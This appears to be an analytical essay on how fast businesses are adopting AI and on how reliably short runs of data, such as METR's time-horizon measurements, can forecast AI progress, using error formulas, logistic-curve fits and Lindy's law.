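| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 43% | Early 2026 |
| US working hours spent using it | 5.2% | Early 2026 |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | September 2025 |
| US firms using AI for any business function | 17.3% | November 2025 |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees using any of eight AI technologies | 20% | Early 2025 |

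People can make AI adoption look fast by quoting executives or slow by quoting the old Census question, so changes over time in answers to the same question are more informative. In the EU, the share of firms using AI stayed near 8% from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

### What firms have gained so far

Bick and colleagues asked AI users how much time the technology had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all American workers, including those who don't use AI, the savings came to 2.3% of working time, which works out to about two hours a week for each user. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, but their answers roughly match the results of experiments.

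Bick and colleagues also found that US industries with 10 percentage points more AI use had about 2.9 points of extra productivity growth between 2022 and 2025. They warn that this doesn't show cause and effect. If AI had caused the extra growth, its use by 43% of workers would have raised productivity by about 12% in three years, five times the time savings that workers report. More likely, thriving industries also tend to adopt new software early.

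The use of AI has grown faster than its reported effect on profits. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That was up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

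Profits are an imperfect measure of AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. A company that is reorganising also pays for new systems and training before it benefits. Flat profits could therefore mean that AI isn't helping, that customers are getting the gains, or that companies are still in the expensive early stage.

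Software provides a more direct test. The economists Mert Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan. Writing code is only one step between an idea and a program that people use. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, check that it works with the rest of the product and persuade customers to try it. AI has sped up coding much more than these other steps, just as early electric motors powered factories that otherwise worked as before.

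### Why fast adoption may not lead to deep use

ChatGPT spread quickly because people already had the equipment to use it. To get electricity, a family had to wait for a company to run a cable down the street and then pay an electrician to wire the house. To try ChatGPT, they needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection. Those had taken decades to spread, so ChatGPT's early growth partly reflects earlier investment. ChatGPT was also free, and a user who didn't like it could close the page.

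Improvements to AI models also reach users quickly. Epoch found that almost all paying developers who use Anthropic's models through one popular service move to the newest model within two months. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy one, but a company that has built its work around an AI model can often replace the model by changing a line of code. Once companies have reorganised around AI, they could benefit from better models much faster than manufacturers benefited from better motors.

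Reorganising is still the hard part. An employee can use a chatbot to draft an email without asking anyone, but before an AI agent can handle insurance claims, the insurer has to give it access to customer records, decide which claims a person must check, and work out who is responsible for its mistakes. Employees may never have written down much of what the agent needs to know. Using AI this way also costs more, because an agent that works all day needs far more compute than a chatbot that answers a few questions.

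Management seems to make a large difference to how much workers use AI. Bick and colleagues found that workers use it more in companies that encourage it and provide the tools. Differences in encouragement, jobs, industries and workforces statistically account for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. American and European workers can use much the same models, so the gap probably has little to do with the technology.

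### Will AI spread like a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's major economic effects to take decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They describe four stages, as Second Thoughts explains:

1. Researchers invent a new method.
2. Companies turn it into a product.
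3. People and firms start using the product.
4. Organisations change their procedures, jobs and rules to make good use of it.

The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers need to see how a product fails in practice before they can improve it. Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a program for detecting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. If each round of improvement has to wait for real use, AI can't become very capable at most jobs long before it is widely used.

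Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% in three. But a computer was expensive, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours than people use AI. Measured by hours of use, AI might turn out to have spread more slowly.

People who expect faster change have two main replies. One is that capable AI agents could do much of the reorganising themselves. Earlier technologies required people to redesign work around the machine, but an AI agent might learn to use a company's existing software and follow its procedures. If established companies were too slow, new ones built entirely around AI could take their customers, as Uber took customers from taxi firms.

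In AT&T's reorganisation, an AI agent could have designed the new numbering system, planned the billing and written the directories, but it couldn't have rewired the exchanges, given regulators' consent or made customers willing to dial. Much more of an office's reorganisation consists of documents and software, so agents could plausibly do a larger share of it. Managers would still need to trust them with the task, and that takes time if mistakes have serious consequences.

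The other reply is that AI could have large effects before it spreads widely, if a software-only feedback loop gives a few AI companies much more capable systems while most firms are still learning to use chatbots. METR's finding that AI has accelerated Anthropic's research partly supports this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest answer is that such systems would still lack experience of most real jobs, although this matters less in programming.

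AI's modest effects so far are consistent with both sides of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them at this stage, but so does anyone who thinks AI will transform companies only once it can work reliably without supervision. How those effects change as the models improve would be stronger evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right if models keep getting better while profits, software releases and the share of work done with AI rise by only a few points a year. Their case would be stronger if new companies built around AI, which have no old procedures to replace, ran into the same delays as old ones.

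The opposing view would gain support if the time between a new AI ability and its routine use in ordinary firms kept shrinking, or if small new companies began taking large amounts of business from established ones. For AI companies, the sign would be a lasting acceleration in the quality of new models, even if few outsiders use them. Hours spent using AI will become a less useful measure as agents improve, because a worker who hands an agent a full day's task may spend only ten minutes with it. Researchers will need to measure how much useful work the agent completes.

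## What can a few months of AI progress tell us?

A lasting acceleration at AI companies would be important evidence, but people often have to judge AI's pace from a few months of data, during which developers may release only three or four major models. Research on older technologies shows that forecasts based on so little data can be very wrong.

### Why trend forecasts go wrong

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple way to forecast a technology's cost, which assumes that the cost will keep changing at its average yearly rate over the past few years. They used cost records for 53 improving technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates, using only the six years of costs up to each date, and compared them with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391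 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

They treat a technology's cost as a steady trend plus random shocks:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is the shock in year t, such as a lucky invention or a shortage of materials. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if an invention halves the cost this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. The cost can therefore move far from its old trend line.

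Unpredictable future shocks can make a forecast wrong. If each period's shock has a typical size of K, its variance is K², and the total variance after τ periods is τK².

The forecaster can also get the trend itself wrong. An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in every future period, so this error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². Adding the two variances gives

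variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

This form of the formula, from Lafond and colleagues, assumes that the forecaster knows K. In practice, forecasters have to estimate K from the same few changes, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The adjustment is tiny with plenty of data, but it triples the variance when m is 4, and the formula doesn't work when m is 3 or less.

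### A forecast three years ahead

Suppose some measure of AI has a typical shock of half a doubling per quarter, and someone wants to forecast it 12 quarters ahead. With four quarters of past changes, and K known,

variance = 0.5² × (12 + 12²/4) = 0.25 × 48 = 12

The variance is 12, so the typical error is about 3.5 doublings, or a factor of 11. With 24 quarters of data, the variance falls to 4.5 and the typical error to a factor of about 4.

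| Quarters of past data | Error from future shocks (doublings) | Error from the wrong trend (doublings) | Typical total error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | Factor of 11 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | Factor of 7 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Factor of 4 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 0 | Factor of 3 |

If the measure has been doubling every quarter, the forecast is 12 doublings over three years, or about 4,100-fold growth. With only four quarters of data, anything from 370-fold to 45,000-fold is within one typical error of that forecast.

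Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. If AI behaves the same way, the typical error rises from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30 with four quarters of data, and from a factor of 4 to a factor of 8 with 24 quarters.

They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. The fastest-improving technology they studied was DNA sequencing, whose typical yearly shock was as large as its average yearly improvement. AI is improving even faster on some measures, so half a doubling per quarter may be too low an estimate of its shocks. But their data measure costs, and nobody has shown that benchmark results behave the same way.

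### The doubling time depends on the starting date

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it calculated the doubling time of the time horizon over three periods. The last two columns of the table extrapolate each rate measured on the new tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
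| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,300-fold |

(The figure for 2019 onwards still uses old results for three early models, which METR didn't test again.)

These results are consistent because growth seems to have sped up, but it's unclear whether the faster pace will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that AI will complete software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) at the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues, or at the end of 2029 if growth follows the long-run pace.

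The evidence for a speed-up was weak at first. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that growth since 2023 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. METR noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024, but it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Later models fitted the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons* still forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Developers could then no longer increase spending on it much faster than their total budgets.

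More history usually improves a forecast. Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors with longer records, up to the 16 years of changes they could test properly. But longer records help only if the underlying pace is stable. If AI did switch to an 89-day doubling time in 2024, a forecast based on the long-run rate will be about 110 times too low after three years, a much bigger error than the factor of 11 in the example above. If the faster pace is temporary, a forecast based on it could be too high by just as much.

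Even 20 years of data can mislead when a field changes. According to Erdil, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their field had come in the previous 20 years. Hanson extrapolated from their answers and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. That date looks much too distant today, because most of the progress since 2012 has come from methods that few researchers were using during those 20 years.

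### What distorts a short window

The measured pace of AI progress depends partly on when companies choose to release their models. If the time horizon doubles twice between two models released six months apart, the doubling time is three months. If the company had held back the second model for another two months, the measured doubling time would have been four months. The same delay at the end of a seven-year series would increase the doubling time by only about 2%.

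Such delays happen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. Anyone who looked only at public models would have missed them. METR also doesn't test every public model. As of its May 2026 update, it had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

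A few tasks can also strongly affect the newest results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

When METR left out publicly available tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. The model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, the difference equals about two months of progress.

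A model's time horizon can fall when its scores improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve that METR fits to the success rates, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and the time horizon is longer. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed the result by a factor of up to about 1.5.

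Revised methods can also change estimates of the recent trend. Using a larger task set lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, but its long-run estimate stayed at 196 days.

Long series are more reliable because many errors affect every model in the same way. If METR overestimates how long people take on all its tasks by a factor of two, every time horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain task times and people's failed attempts, the time horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling times changed by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

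Errors that affect only the newest models don't cancel out, and they distort short series more than long ones. If METR's latest value is one doubling too high, the error accounts for a third of the growth in a series with three doublings, but only a twelfth in a series with twelve. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that METR's data show a clear trend over several years but barely separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later.

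Someone who has seen the data can also choose a period that suits their argument. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes on 19 November. That is a doubling time of 247 days, which looks like a slowdown. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes. Ending the period with that model instead gives 137 days, which looks like a speed-up. The best protection is to choose the period in advance, or to report several.

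### A false acceleration and a false plateau

AI progress appeared to speed up sharply in early 2025 because two strong models happened to come out close together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February, and o3, a real improvement, reached 94 minutes only 51 days later. If the time horizon had kept doubling at that pace, every 68 days, it would have reached about 14 hours by 19 November. The best model METR had measured by that date still had a time horizon of under three hours.

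Naam thinks forecasters are making a similar mistake now. He may be right, but the slow growth he found in OpenAI's internal work covers only four months, which is as weak a basis for a sceptic's conclusion as for a forecaster's. He also compares everyday work with a benchmark, so the gap could come from differences between everyday work and benchmark tasks rather than a change in AI's pace.

The false plateau also dates from 2025. Soon after METR published its first results, the post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people who used them to predict AGI before 2030. In the comments, the author wrote that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued. The post argued that ordinary language models had stopped improving at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and that later gains came only from reasoning models, which work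 through a problem step by step before they answer. A commenter replied that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

METR (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months, so progress didn't stall. The author later added a note to the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" The post also claimed that repeated small improvements to current methods won't lead to AGI soon, and METR's results can't show whether that's true.

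### Exponential or logistic?

A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits one to METR's data. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's values for models released around that June were close to 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes.

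Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model had exceeded the forecast. METR's results support him. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that same month with a time horizon of about 12 hours, and the bottom of METR's confidence interval was 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, had already passed 200 minutes, but Ge and colleagues' data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

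However, Opus 4.6 was also far above METR's long-run exponential. A time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, doubling every 196 days, would reach only three and a half hours a year later. The new model's result ruled out the low ceiling but didn't show that the long-run exponential was right.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which Alexander's objection doesn't fully rebut, multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The language-model curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

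They prove that a product of such curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. Steady progress may therefore depend on a series of inventions, each of which eventually stops producing gains. Alexander gives a similar account of the airspeed record, in which jet engines took over once propellers had reached their limits. Both sides accept that trends end but disagree about whether anyone can tell when.

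METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so the original task set can't show what happened after July. If later models had all scored about 16 hours, the reason might have been that the tests had too few hard tasks. METR's November update, which used longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau that summer. But Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and abilities that depend on judgment may follow a different growth curve.

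### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The formula for a logistic curve shows why Ge and colleagues' method was so fragile:

h(t) = C ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point and k sets the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so

h(t) ≈ C × e^(k(t − t₀))

The early part of a logistic curve looks like an ordinary exponential. It looks the same if the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, so early data fit a low ceiling soon or a high ceiling later almost equally well. METR says it didn't fit a logistic curve for this reason, since tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

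The fit also depends on how the error is measured. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple curve to the time horizons in minutes, so the few long, recent ones counted for far more than the early ones. METR fits the logarithms, which gives each doubling equal weight. Measured in minutes, the logistic curve fitted better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't fair, and they present their work as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not a rigorous forecast.

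The same mathematics should make enthusiasts cautious. At its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, a logistic curve is only a factor of two below the exponential it resembled at the start. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about that large in each direction, so AI could be halfway to a ceiling before one model's result clearly showed the slowdown.

### How long should a trend last?

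Alexander advises studying what drives a trend. For AI, that means looking at data centres, chips and methods, including the supply limits that could stop their growth. For someone who can't do that, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

The rule assumes that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. Let u be the share of its life that has already passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted for a time T, its total life is T/u. It will end within a further time t if u is at least T/(T + t), so

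P(trend ends within t) = t ÷ (T + t)

Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years is 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%. For a three-month-old trend, the chance of ending within a year is 12 ÷ (3 + 12), or 80%.

The weakness of the rule is that somebody has to choose the starting date. AI has several possible ones:

| Starting point | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within one year | Within two years |
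|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First trainable neural networks | About 70 years | 1% | 3% |
| Start of the current era, on Alexander's dating | 7 years | 13% | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons | About 3 years | 25% | 40% |
| Anthropic's recent speed-up | About 1 year | 50% | 67% |

These figures can all be reasonable because they describe different trends. Anthropic's speed-up could end while AI continued to improve at its earlier pace. The rule also doesn't predict what comes next, and a trend can end because progress gets faster. People rarely come across trends at random. They tend to notice AI when it has just done something impressive, which may be during an unusually fast period.

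The rule leaves out evidence about what might stop a trend, as fusion shows. In 1995, tokamaks had been improving rapidly for 26 years, so the rule would have given that trend a 7% chance of ending within two years, but it ended almost at once. One failure doesn't refute a 7% estimate, but anyone who had looked at the cost of the next machine would have had good reason to choose a higher one.

### What a short run of data can justify

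A few months of data can refute a claim that AI has reached a ceiling. If someone says that models can't get past three-hour tasks, one well-measured model at 12 hours is enough to refute the claim, whether that model came out early or late. The test must still have harder tasks left, the result must exceed the ceiling by more than the margin of error, and the developer must not have trained the model on the test.

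We can learn much less about the long-run rate from the same few months. In the earlier example, four quarters with an average of one doubling each have a standard error of 0.25 doublings. The plausible range, two standard errors either way, is 0.5 to 1.5 doublings per quarter, or a doubling time of two to six months. Zero growth is well outside that range, so the data can show that AI is improving, but not how fast it will improve over the next decade.

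Short records are much better for short forecasts than for long ones. With four quarters of data and the same shocks, the typical error one quarter ahead is a factor of about 1.5. With 24 quarters, it would only fall to 1.4. We can therefore roughly predict the next few models from a few recent ones.

A short pause isn't strong evidence of a plateau. In the same example, if the time horizon doubles every 196 days, about one in six quarters will show no improvement. A year without improvement would happen only about 3% of the time and would be a serious warning. At an 89-day doubling time, even a single quarter without improvement would have only about a 2% chance. Stalled progress would therefore cast doubt on the recent fast pace much sooner than on the long-run trend.

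Access to a company's private data doesn't remove the problem. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

Forecasts are even more sensitive to whether growth will keep speeding up. METR cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project that includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Estimating it requires measuring how the growth rate changes, which takes more data than measuring the growth rate.
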